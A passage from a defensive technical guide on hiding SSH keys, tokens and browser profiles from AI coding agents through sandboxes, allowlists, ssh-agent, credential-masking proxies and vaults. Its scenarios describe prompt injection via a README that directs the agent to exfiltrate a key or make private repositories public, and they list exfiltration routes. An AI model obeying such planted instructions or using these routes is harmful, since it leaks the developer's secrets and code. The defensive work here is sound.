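3. The malware uses them to add itself to every package they can change.
4. Other developers install those packages, and the cycle repeats.

The ChainDrop worm spread this way through npm in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count of over 1,300 by the security company Aikido. Both reports date from 5 August, so the difference may reflect how the researchers counted. On either count, the malware used stolen credentials to alter more software than any single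 developer's backups could repair.

### The failing test under three network settings

The developer's agent has read the README and is trying to send the SSH key to the web address given there. The sandbox doesn't restrict what the agent can read, but lets it write only to the project. The table compares three network settings, assuming the developer approves no exceptions.

| Sites that commands can reach | Sending the key to the README's address | Other ways out for the key | Work on the test |
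|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | The model's maker; a file that runs later | Possible if the libraries are already installed |
| A package registry | Fails | The same, plus a published package | Possible, including most library downloads |
| A package registry and GitHub | Fails | The same, plus a GitHub repository that an attacker can read | Possible, including downloads from GitHub |

With the network off, the instruction in the README fails as written. But if the agent has already printed the key, the model's maker has it. The setting is also inconvenient if the test needs a new library. Codex cloud handles this by running set-up scripts with full internet access, removing any secrets they needed, and then, by default, starting the agent offline. A developer could do something similar by installing libraries first, but the Nx malware stole its victims' credentials during installation,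 so that step needs a sandbox too, preferably one without the developer's secrets.

Allowing the agent to connect only to a package registry removes the inconvenience and adds fairly little risk. The agent still can't reach the address in the README. An attacker would have to change the instruction so that the agent publishes the key in a package, which takes more effort and is easier to trace to an account. A company can block that route by running an internal copy of the registry that accepts downloads but not uploads.

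Allowing GitHub makes a leak much easier. An attacker only has to change the instruction so that the agent uploads the key to a public repository, as the Nx malware did, instead of to an unknown website. The developer's token is also in the environment, so a command that can reach GitHub can use it to change the developer's code there. For this task, the developer should allow the registry and block GitHub unless the test needs it.

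## Blocking an agent from reading secrets

A deny list blocks the agent from reading the secrets it names and leaves the rest of the disk readable. A read allowlist blocks reads of the home directory or the whole disk, except for the project and the tools it needs. A separate environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, never receives the secrets. These methods are listed from weakest to strongest, mainly by how well they protect forgotten secrets. If nobody remembers the key in `~/.keys/devbox`, a deny list leaves it readable, while the other two methods usually keep it from the agent.

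### Deny lists

Suppose the developer works on Linux and wants to hide the SSH key and the Chrome profile from Claude Code. These settings would do it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.config/google-chrome/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true }
}
```

The rules apply to Claude Code's own file tools and also to shell commands when the sandbox is on. The GitHub token needs a different setting because it isn't in a file. If the developer lists `GITHUB_TOKEN` under `sandbox.credentials` with the mode `deny`, Claude Code removes the variable before each sandboxed command runs. Anthropic says that deny entries from personal, project and company settings are combined, and none can cancel another. A company can therefore block a path for all its developers.

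The `sandbox.credentials` setting doesn't affect hooks or local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. A separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts.

In Codex, the developer can write a permission profile, a feature that OpenAI still labels as beta:

```toml
default_permissions = "fix-test"

[permissions.fix-test]
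extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.config/google-chrome" = "deny"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from Codex's usual rules for editing a project and adds three blocks. The last covers `.env` files inside the project. Profiles control files and network access but not environment variables. The developer can keep the token from Codex by running `env -u GITHUB_TOKEN codex`, which removes the variable before Codex starts.

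#### Patterns that miss a file

A mistake in a deny list usually produces no error. The Codex pattern `**/*.env` matches `.env` but not `.env.production`, because the second name doesn't end in `.env`. On Linux and Windows, Codex also searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and `glob_scan_max_depth` limits the depth of that search. With a limit of three, a `.env` file several folders further down stays readable. Raising the limit covers more files but slows startup.

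If any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally ignores the whole profile and uses the older settings instead.

In Claude Code, the meaning of a path depends on where the developer writes it. In the sandbox settings, `/home/dev/.ssh` is an absolute path. In a `Read` rule, a path with a single leading slash is relative to a folder associated with the settings file, so `Read(/home/dev/.ssh/**)` does not protect that directory. The path in the rule needs to start with two slashes or `~/`. Anthropic also warns that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect, although a developer might expect it to work like git's `.gitignore`.

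With the sandbox off, `Read` rules still block recognised commands such as `cat` and `head`, but they don't block a Python script that opens the file or a `grep -r` that searches the folder without naming the file.

Blocking a file doesn't block copies of it. If someone committed `.env`, that version is still in the git history, and `git show` can print it. A developer can test a blocking rule safely by putting a dummy file in the protected place and asking the agent to open it, first with the file tool and then with a script.

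### Read allowlists

An allowlist for Claude Code can close the home directory to sandboxed commands and reopen the project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env", "./secrets"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.nvm"]
    }
  }
}
```

Here `~/.nvm` holds the developer's copy of Node.js, which the tests need. The settings belong in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, where `.` means the project folder. In the developer's personal settings, `.` would mean `~/.claude`, and the agent would still be unable to read the project.

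Letting the agent read the project again also lets it read any secrets inside, which the blog Arrange Act Assert calls a trap. The configuration therefore blocks `.env` and the `secrets` folder again by name. Inside the project, an allowlist depends on a deny list, with the same risk that someone forgets to list a secret file.

These settings don't affect Claude Code's built-in Read tool. Setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` to true makes the file tools, including Read, reject paths outside the project in every permission mode. It also blocks sandboxed commands from accessing the home directory, mounted drives and other places that hold users' files. A developer who needs the file tools to open another folder has to add it as a working directory, which also lets sandboxed commands write there.

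The Codex profile needs three more lines in its `filesystem` section:

```toml
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.nvm" = "read"
```

The first line blocks access to the whole disk, and the second restores access to a set of system paths, chosen by OpenAI, that common tools need. This is stricter than blocking only the home directory, because it also protects secrets on a second drive or in `/srv`. The rules Codex inherits from `:workspace` keep the project readable and writable.

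#### How overlapping rules work

Both allowlists rely on exceptions inside exceptions. The home directory is closed, the project within it is open, and `.env` within the project is closed. The products resolve such overlaps in different ways:

| Type of rule | Which rule wins |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's `denyRead` and `allowRead` | The one with the narrower path |
| Claude Code's `Read(...)` permission rules | Deny, then ask, then allow, however narrow the path |
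| Codex permission profiles | The more specific path; for the same path, deny, then write, then read |

Each exception works under Claude Code's sandbox rules because it covers a narrower path than the rule it overrides. The project is narrower than `~/`, and `./.env` is narrower than the project. With permission rules, however, if the developer denied `Read(~/**)`, no allow rule could restore access to a project inside the home directory. Broad blocks therefore belong in the sandbox settings, and permission rules suit files that the agent should never read.

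The sandbox's rule for resolving conflicts between `allowRead` and `denyRead` has changed. In May 2026, Anthropic described `allowRead` as taking precedence, which, taken literally, would have made `.env` readable under the configuration above. By October, the setting with the narrower path took precedence. A developer who copies a configuration from an older guide should test it on the installed version.

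#### Folders that tools need

The main difficulty with an allowlist is finding out what to reopen. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, from the software company makandra, gives a working example. The example blocks the home directory, then reopens the project, a second project, the folders of two tools that manage Ruby and Node.js versions, two caches, and `~/.claude`.

Two of makandra's choices could expose secrets despite the read block. The company exempts `~/.claude` from the block so that Claude can answer questions about its own settings, but that folder also holds session transcripts, which may contain keys. The configuration also lets commands connect to every Unix socket so that tests can reach a database. If Docker is running and the developer's account can use it, a command could use Docker's socket to read blocked files.

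Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* combines a closed home directory with a script that removes credentials from the environment before Claude Code starts. It also blocks the Read tool from folders that hold secrets. GitHub's `gh` tool still has to log in, so the project runs it outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie argues that neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can then read the token file. However, when `gh` runs outside the sandbox, `gh auth token` can still print the token unless another rule blocks that command.

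The error from a blocked read depends on the operating system. On Linux, the hidden file usually appears not to exist, while macOS reports "Operation not permitted". An agent that sees the Linux error may try to create the file or look for it elsewhere.

### Sandboxes built on Landlock

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses an allowlist from the start. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, a policy lists the paths the agent may only read and the paths it may also write, and everything else is inaccessible. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the defaults. System folders such as `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` are read-only, and `/sandbox` and `/tmp` are writable. The sandbox applies these limits in four steps:

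1. A supervisor process checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and opens the listed paths.
2. It starts a child process, which switches to a separate user account called `sandbox`.
3. The child applies the Landlock rules to itself.
4. The child adds a filter on system calls and then runs the agent.

NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026) says that a default OpenShell sandbox protects SSH keys with no configuration. This depends partly on the kernel, because by default OpenShell logs a serious warning and runs without Landlock if the kernel doesn't support it. The agent can then read anything the `sandbox` account can. The developer's key would probably still be safe, because that account doesn't own it and OpenShell often runs in a container without the developer's home directory. A stricter setting, `hard_requirement`, stops the sandbox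 from starting if Landlock can't enforce every rule.

The same page says the agent can't get around the file limits by escaping its container. That claim is too strong, because Landlock and the container both depend on the host's kernel, and a kernel flaw could defeat both. NVIDIA's own AI Red Team recommends virtual machines for that reason.

OpenShell's policy format has no way to deny access to a file inside a permitted folder, so the agent can still read a `.env` file in the working folder. OpenShell rejects a policy that makes the whole disk writable, but its documented checks include no such rule for reading. Someone who adds `/` to the read-only list to fix a broken tool could undo most of the protection.

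#### Sandlock and its measured costs

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that confines each command separately without a container or administrator rights. The kernel uses Landlock to enforce rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular server. The kernel can therefore refuse to open the SSH key without involving the supervisor. Sandlock won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12, whereas OpenShell by default would continue with weaker protection.

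Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a modest workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18:

| Test | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo`, median of 20 runs | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis write requests per second, median of 5 runs | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
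| Redis read requests per second, median of 5 runs | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |

Sandlock adds about 5 ms per command, which is too short for a person to notice. Docker takes roughly a quarter of a second. For an agent that runs 100 commands, each in a new container, that adds up to about 26 seconds, compared with about half a second for Sandlock. If the agent stays in one container, Docker has to start only once, so the difference matters less.

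The Redis results are weak evidence of how much a read allowlist slows a program, because Redis is a database that works mostly in memory and opens few files once it is running. A build that opens thousands of files would be a better test. Wang and Zheng measured a delay when the supervisor has to intervene. When both ends of a connection were sandboxed, a short message took 55 microseconds to make a round trip, compared with 20 without a sandbox. The difference is negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

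Ten checks of the limits, including reads outside the permitted folders, all gave the right result. Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` worked once they had access to their temporary folders. These checks show that the basic design works, but they didn't include a determined attack or a wide range of development tools.

### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

The developer can run the agent somewhere the secret was never stored, instead of blocking access to the secret on the developer's account. The whole harness can run there, not just its shell commands.

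#### A second user account

The simplest way to block an agent from reading secrets is to run it under a second account on the same computer. The developer creates a user called `agent`, gives it access to the project and starts the harness from that account. The kernel's ordinary permission checks then protect the developer's SSH key, because only the developer's account can read it. NVIDIA recommends running agents as their own user where possible.

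Running the agent under a separate account protects only files that other accounts can't read. Many programs create files that anyone on the computer can open, and on some Linux systems the home directory is open to other users. A token in a carelessly saved settings file may still be exposed. Secrets in environment variables may be exposed too, depending on how the developer switches accounts. On Linux, `sudo -i -u agent` normally starts with a fresh environment, while `sudo -E -u agent` asks to carry over the developer's variables, including the GitHub token.

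#### Containers and convenience mounts

A container leaves out the developer's home directory unless someone adds it. A minimal command mounts only the project:

```
docker run -it -v "$PWD":/work -w /work node:22 bash
```

People often remove this protection when something doesn't work. If `git push` fails, a common fix is to add `-v ~/.ssh:/root/.ssh:ro`, which mounts the user's SSH keys in the container. The `ro` stops the agent from changing the keys, but not from copying them. Adding `-e GITHUB_TOKEN` also lets the agent read the token. Mounting Docker's socket is worse, because the agent can use it to reach the whole disk.

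Secrets can also build up inside an environment that lasts for months. A developer logs in to a service once, and the login is still there when the agent works on an unrelated project. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task, or rebuilding a long-lived one on a schedule, for example every week.

#### SideKernel's virtual machine

A virtual machine runs its own kernel instead of sharing the host's as a container does, so malicious code would also have to break out of the program that runs the machine. SideKernel, a macOS sandbox built by Prasakis, uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. When the developer types `sidekernel` in a folder, it starts a new microVM, where a small program mounts that folder, opens network ports and gives the developer a terminal. Claude Code runs entirely inside the microVM, while its login stays on the Mac.

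If the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it can run a command called `sk-drop`, and the developer approves the request in a window on the Mac. This is safer than mounting the home directory, but an injected instruction could make the agent ask for the SSH key. The key would then stay secret only if the developer noticed and refused the request.

Starting SideKernel in the home directory would mount everything there, including the SSH key and browser profile, so the agent could read them. SideKernel also copies the user's Claude skills into the machine, along with any credentials written into their code. It has no store for other secrets yet, so developers may be tempted to paste tokens into the machine. If they then run `save`, which keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions, those tokens could reappear in every later sandbox.

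Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. The tests measured convenience, such as whether pasted images and installed packages worked, so they don't show which sandbox protects secrets best. Prasakis designed the tests and built one of the products, although he set the pass criteria beforehand. No one has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

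Some of the results show how isolation limits daily use. In all five sandboxes, programs received no notification when the developer edited a file on the Mac, so a tool that reruns tests after each change might not rerun them. SideKernel can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's model, but it can't add an exception for just a package registry. Because it runs Linux, it also can't test native Mac applications.

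In Prasakis's survey, four of the 33 current and former users of isolation tools complained that the tools were slow or slowed down their computers. He doesn't report a startup time.

### Git over SSH after hiding the key

The agent can fix the test and commit the change without the SSH key, unless the developer signs commits with it. According to Anthropic, pushing the commit to a server over SSH works in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux if the developer has allowed the server and git can read the key, so the push fails once a rule hides `~/.ssh`. On macOS, the push fails even if git can read the key, because git's SSH connection can't authenticate to the sandbox's proxy.

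The developer has several ways to restore access:

- **Reopen one key.** NVIDIA gives the example of permitting `~/.ssh/gitlab-key` while the rest of the folder stays closed. The agent can still steal that key, but not the others.
- **Switch to HTTPS.** Git then needs a token instead of a key, so the developer has to protect the token.
- **Run `git push` outside the sandbox.** The command then has the developer's full access and can contact any server. Excluding every git command is riskier, because options such as `-c` can make git run another program.
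- **Push by hand.** The agent commits, and the developer reviews the change and pushes it from an ordinary terminal.

Pushing by hand takes a few seconds and exposes nothing new, so it works for the failing test but not for an agent that has to open pull requests overnight.

### The developer's three secrets under each method

The table shows what a shell command could read while the agent works on the failing test. It assumes that the rules work as documented and that the agent can't leave the sandbox.

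| Method | SSH key | Browser profile | GitHub token in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny list for `~/.ssh` only | Blocked | Readable | Readable |
| Deny list for all three, in Claude Code | Blocked | Blocked | Removed |
| Allowlist that closes the home directory | Blocked | Blocked | Readable |
| Separate account with a fresh environment | Blocked | Blocked if the folder is private | Absent |
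| Container or virtual machine with only the project | Absent | Absent | Absent unless passed in |

The allowlist covers only files, so a developer who blocks access to the home directory still has to remove the token from the environment separately. Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting does this for sandboxed commands, but it may not be enough when Claude Code itself runs in a container with the compatibility setting `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`. That setting lets commands see the container's other processes, so a command might be able to read the token from Claude Code's own environment. It is safer to remove the token before starting Claude Code.

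None of the methods automatically protects a production password in the project's `.env` file, because the agent needs the folder that contains it. The developer can mount an empty file over `.env` in a container, or block the file with a deny rule in Claude Code or Codex, but tests that load it will then fail. Using test credentials in `.env` instead protects the production password and lets the tests run, provided the production values aren't still in the git history.

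## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

Hiding a credential from an agent also prevents legitimate uses of it. The agent can't push over SSH without the SSH key or open a pull request without the GitHub token. For tasks that need a login, a program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and use it for the agent. The agent can then act on the service without having a credential it could print, commit or upload.

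### ssh-agent and hardware keys

SSH has long supported this arrangement. When the developer logs in to a server with a key pair, the private key stays on the developer's computer. The SSH program signs a message with it, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key. The message includes an identifier for that connection, so a thief who copies the signature can't use it to log in over another one.

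Since only the signature has to leave the computer, one program can sign and another can connect to the server. `ssh-agent` does the signing. When git needs to log in, SSH connects to `ssh-agent` through a Unix socket, requests a list of its keys, sends it the message to sign and gets back a signature. The protocol has no request for the private key.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes, the company's sandbox for coding agents, forwards the user's `ssh-agent` into the sandbox. Processes there can request signatures for git over SSH or for commits, but they can't read or copy a private key. The sandbox's network rules still limit which servers these processes can reach. Forwarding is on by default, although kits (packaged agent configurations) in Docker's newest format have to request it.

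A developer using Claude Code may have to allow access to the `ssh-agent` socket, as Apache Magpie's developers did. The developer also has to block access to the key file, because `ssh-agent` protects only the copy of the key in its own memory. If `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` is readable and has no passphrase, a command can copy the key from there.

A hardware key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that creates the private key on its own chip and signs there, so an agent can use the key without being able to read it. OpenSSH still keeps a file in `~/.ssh` for it, but the file is useless without the device. By default, OpenSSH also requires a touch on the device for each signature, so malicious code can't log in while the developer is away. The command `ssh-add -c` adds a similar check in software, making `ssh-agent` require confirmation before each use of a key.

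A touch proves only that someone is there. Most of these devices have no screen, so the developer can't see which login the signature is for. A developer expecting a `git push` might approve a different login that a malicious script started at the same moment.

Signing doesn't help with the developer's GitHub token, because GitHub expects the token itself in each request. A program outside the sandbox therefore has to add the token after the request leaves.

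### Credential injection in Claude Code

Claude Code calls its version of this masking. Suppose the developer masks `GITHUB_TOKEN` and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. Anthropic describes what then happens when the agent runs a command that contacts GitHub:

1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and puts it in `GITHUB_TOKEN` in place of the real value.
2. The command reads the variable, writes the placeholder into its request and connects through the sandbox's egress proxy.
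3. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is on the sandbox's list of allowed domains.
4. The proxy decrypts the request.
5. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is on the token's own list of hosts, called `injectHosts`, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub.

The command works as usual, but neither it nor anything it logs contains the real token. In Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills, the most common fault was scripts printing credentials during debugging. If the variable is masked, such a script puts only the placeholder into the model's context, the session transcript and any file the agent commits.

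Masking works only if the developer has turned on Claude Code's experimental decryption setting, `network.tlsTerminate`. If it is off, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the command fails but the token is not exposed. Anthropic also warns that `gh` may fail to verify certificates in the macOS sandbox. Anthropic's usual fix is to run `gh` outside the sandbox, where `gh` has the developer's stored login.

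Anything that runs outside the sandbox, including a command the agent retries there, still receives the real variable. Masking also doesn't help programs that bypass the proxy, so masking the password in a database address hides the password, but the tests usually can't connect.

A masking rule lets the proxy send a real credential to a host, so Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, a malicious project could have the proxy send the developer's token to its author's server. A project's deny rules still apply, and they override masking. For a task that doesn't involve GitHub, such as fixing the failing test, denying the token is safer than masking it.

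#### Signing AWS requests again

Replacing text doesn't work for Amazon's cloud, AWS, because the secret key never appears in the request. The program uses the key to compute a signature, in a scheme called SigV4. In simplified form:

*k* = derive(secret key, date, region, service)

signature = HMAC(*k*, summary of the request)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. A signed AWS request carries a code computed with the secret key from a summary of the request, which covers its type, its address, some of its headers and usually its contents. AWS computes the code again with its own copy of the key and rejects the request if the two codes differ.

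When a secret key is used to sign requests, a command that has only a placeholder for the key computes the wrong signature. The request doesn't contain the placeholder, so the proxy has nothing to replace. The proxy has to compute a new signature with the real key, much like `ssh-agent` does.

Before the proxy can re-sign an AWS request, it has to recognise that the request was signed with a placeholder key. The secret key isn't sent in the request, but the access key ID that identifies it is, so Anthropic tells users to mask both. The proxy then finds the placeholder ID, looks up the real pair and signs the request again. If a user masks only the secret key, the request contains the real ID, so the proxy finds no placeholder and doesn't replace the bad signature, and AWS rejects the request.

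The proxy can't recompute some signatures, including those for streaming uploads and presigned URLs, which carry the signature in the web address. It blocks these requests by default. Other products don't re-sign requests at all. Zuplo's *Claude Managed Agents* says that with Anthropic's vaults for its hosted agents, a program that signs a request with the placeholder produces an invalid signature.

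#### Masked files on Linux and macOS

Many tools keep their tokens in files. GitHub's `gh`, for example, may store one in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, along with ordinary settings. The developer can mask this file and supply a pattern that identifies the secret.

On Linux, a sandboxed command then reads a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the token. `gh` can still read its other settings, and the proxy supplies the token when the request goes out. On macOS, the command can't read the file, so `gh` can't log in with it. This is probably because Bubblewrap can mount a different file over the real one, whereas a Seatbelt profile can only allow or refuse access to the real one.

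On Linux, if the pattern doesn't match anything in the file, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. This is harmless when the file contains no token, but dangerous because a later version of a tool might write its token in a format that the pattern misses. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead. Claude Code also blocks anything it can't mask safely, such as a whole folder or a file larger than 8 MiB.

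An agent can't use a masked SSH key, even on Linux. SSH and AWS tools both compute signatures from their keys, but Claude Code's proxy re-signs only AWS requests. To let the agent use an SSH key without reading it, the developer needs `ssh-agent`.

### Docker, cloud sessions and connector vaults

Other products also keep the credential outside the sandbox, but they differ in what they give the agent and how they limit its use:

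| System | Where the real credential stays | What the agent's code holds | Where the credential can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code masking | The user's machine | A placeholder | Listed hosts, or every allowed domain if the user lists none |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user's machine, usually in the system keychain | A placeholder | Domains set for each service |
| Git proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions | Anthropic's servers | A limited credential for the proxy | GitHub |
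| Connector vaults | The servers of the company hosting the agent | Nothing for a connector; a placeholder for an environment variable | One MCP server, or approved hosts |

#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker's proxy runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox. For services it supports, such as GitHub and OpenAI, it overwrites the header that carries the login, whatever the agent put there. This gives some protection against attacks like the one on Claude Cowork, where the agent uploaded files with an API key the attacker had supplied. Anthropic fixed that with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. Overwriting the login should have a similar effect, because the upload would go to the user's account instead of the attacker's.

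For other services, the user can set up a custom secret, which works more like Claude Code's masking. Docker replaces the placeholder with the real secret only in chosen request headers, never in the body. Otherwise, an agent could write the placeholder into a file, upload the file to an approved site and read the real secret there.

The user can also have Docker fetch a token when it needs one, for example by running `gh auth token` on the host. Docker warns users to keep any helper program that fetches tokens outside folders the sandbox can write to. If the helper were in the project, the agent could edit it, and Docker would then run the altered program on the host. The token's confidentiality therefore depends on the integrity of the program that fetches it.

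#### The Git proxy for cloud sessions

Claude Code can also run in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted elsewhere on those servers and never enter the virtual machine. Git inside the machine uses a limited credential instead. A proxy outside the machine checks this credential, replaces it with the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

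This proxy inspects GitHub requests and blocks some of them. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, it allows API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session, and it blocks branch deletions and tag pushes. It also blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two API formats, which breaks commands such as `gh pr`.

The proxy no longer limits which branches the agent can change. When Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, *Beyond permission prompts* said the proxy checked, for example, that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch. One of Anthropic's security pages still describes such a limit, but the more detailed documentation of cloud environments says there is none and recommends setting branch rules on GitHub. A developer who relied on the older description could leave the main branch open to the agent.

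For services other than GitHub, users can store network secrets, which a separate proxy adds to requests for hosts that the users list. Adding a secret usually also lets a session reach those hosts, even if its network settings would otherwise block them. Anthropic never sends these secrets to its own API or to the main public package registries.

#### Connector vaults

A connector links an agent to an outside service, often through an MCP server. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that each connector token is tied to the web address of one MCP server, and Anthropic adds the token when the agent connects there. OpenAI has a similar vault and also connects to the MCP server itself. The agent's code never sends the credential, so it doesn't need even a placeholder.

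Both companies' vaults also hold secrets for environment variables. The sandbox contains a placeholder, which is replaced with the real value when a request leaves the sandbox. OpenAI's vault never returns a stored secret, even when a developer requests its record. Anthropic can renew connector tokens when they expire, so the agent doesn't need the longer-lived credential used for renewal.

These vaults serve agents on the companies' own servers. They don't protect a token still in a shell or file on the developer's machine, and they move some of the risk to the companies, which each hold many customers' credentials in one place.

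### The Corvic experiment

Published tests of these systems are scarce. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one called Corvic Security Vault, in which the agent's code receives only the name of a connector. The vault adds the credential as a header when the code sends a request to the host configured for that connector.

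The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, inside the sandbox where Corvic runs agents' Python code. One used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other a connector for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each check, or probe, beforehand. They scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so that a broken connector would not count as a security success or failure.

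They needed both a request that should succeed and requests that should fail. If they had tested only whether the credential stayed away from other sites, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed. The checks found the following:

- **Use of the credential.** The code asked GitHub which user it was logged in as, without supplying any login. GitHub replied with a valid identity, so the vault must have added the credential.
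- **Places where code might find it.** The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none contained a recognisable secret. Twelve common locations for credential files were empty. The request that the code had prepared for GitHub didn't contain the credential either.
- **Other destinations.** Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, showed no login header and nothing resembling a token. OpenAI's API reported missing authentication in both experiments, including when the GitHub connector was attached.
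- **Cloud identity.** Machines in a cloud can often get temporary credentials from a special local address. Requests to the Amazon and Google versions timed out after six seconds.

All 16 scored probes had the expected security outcome. One group of five tested whether the credential stayed tied to its host, and the other six groups had one or two probes each.

The FRED connector failed because the vault's settings put its key in a header, while FRED reads the key from the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error, and no credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues report the failure as a reminder that storing a key safely doesn't ensure that it reaches the service in the right form.

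The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a security test. No FRED request succeeded, so the researchers couldn't show that the vault was adding the key at all. The key may have been absent from the echo services partly because the connector wasn't working. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the same connector logged in to GitHub and sent no visible credential to two echo services.

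Corvic employees ran this study on their company's own product. They call it small and acknowledge that 16 probes can't show how often such a system fails. They didn't repeat the probes to check whether the results varied, and their search for known token formats could have missed an unusual one. They also didn't test redirects, in which an approved site sends a program to another address, or attacks that change where a hostname leads. The tests included no attempts to steal the credential and no injected instructions to misuse it. The study shows that the basic mechanism worked for one GitHub connector on one day, but gives little evidence of how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

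### Binding a credential to its destination

A proxy that adds credentials needs a rule for where each may go. For a credential *c* and a request *r*:

add(*c*, *r*) only if host(*r*) is in approved(*c*)

Without this rule, the agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real token. A list of allowed domains for the whole sandbox isn't a good substitute, because a site that is safe to download from may not be safe to send a GitHub token to.

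If the developer masks a token without listing any `injectHosts`, Claude Code's proxy will by default send the real value to every domain the sandbox allows. If the sandbox allows both a package registry and GitHub, a command could send the npm token to GitHub. Listing one host for each token prevents this and takes a minute.

OpenClaw is stricter and sends a secret only to hosts listed by exact name, without wildcards, so a secret with no listed host is never sent. Docker permits wildcards for custom secrets, so `*.example.com` covers every name one level below `example.com`. Wildcards are convenient for a service with many addresses, but some hosting companies give each customer a name under the company's own domain, so an attacker could rent an address that matches the wildcard.

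A service can also try to make the proxy send a credential to another server. When a program logs in to a private registry of container images, the registry may reply with the address of a separate login server. If the proxy sent the password to any address the registry gave, the registry could choose who received it. Docker accepts login servers on the registry's own host and a few built-in pairs of registry and login server. The user has to approve any other login server, and its address has to match the approved one exactly, including the path.

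The list of approved destinations protects the credential only if the proxy checks every request against it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes recorded the destinations users had approved but did not recheck them on later runs, which could expose stored keys to an attacker until Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026. Keeping the key out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because without a destination check the proxy will still send the key.

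### Misuse through an approved service

Suppose the developer has masked the GitHub token and approved only `api.github.com`. Someone edits the instruction in the library's README to direct the agent to make the developer's private repositories public. The agent sends the request with the placeholder. Because the host is approved, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token, and GitHub receives a valid request from the developer's account.

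The proxy is now a confused deputy because it uses the developer's authority to carry out a request from whoever wrote the README. Kenney and colleagues apply this idea, which they credit to Hardy, to agents that hold broad authority and accept instructions from untrusted sources. A malicious library could also make the request when the tests run, without involving the model, because every command in the sandbox can use the same placeholder.

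`ssh-agent` has the same weakness. A process that can reach its socket can log in to any server that accepts the key, if the network rules allow the connection. It can also sign a commit that contains a back door, which GitHub may mark as verified.

Keeping the token from the agent still limits the attack. The attacker has to work through the developer's sandbox while it is running, whereas many tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked from anywhere days later. Closing the sandbox ends this access, unless the attacker has already used it to gain another way in. For example, if the GitHub token has the necessary permissions, the attacker could send a request that adds their own SSH key to the developer's account or to a repository. That key would keep working after the developer closed the sandbox and replaced the token. A developer who suspects misuse should also check both the account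 and its repositories for new keys.

Misuse is also hard to notice. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through a tool, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

#### Checking the action as well as the host

A proxy that can read requests can also refuse some of them. In a tutorial for OpenShell, NVIDIA has the user ask Claude Code to push a file to GitHub. The push fails despite the user's valid token, because the default policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. The same rule would stop the README's author from making a repository public.

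The tutorial handles the token badly by telling the user to paste it into the conversation. This sends the token to the model's maker and leaves it in the agent's context. The network rule limits what the agent can do with the token inside the sandbox, but it can't protect the copy already sent to the model's maker.

Restricting an agent's actions works best when its task requires few of them. An agent that only reads issues needs no write access, but one that opens pull requests has to write to GitHub. A proxy can confine that agent to one repository but can't distinguish a good change from a back door, so someone still has to review the code.

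#### Secrets in replies

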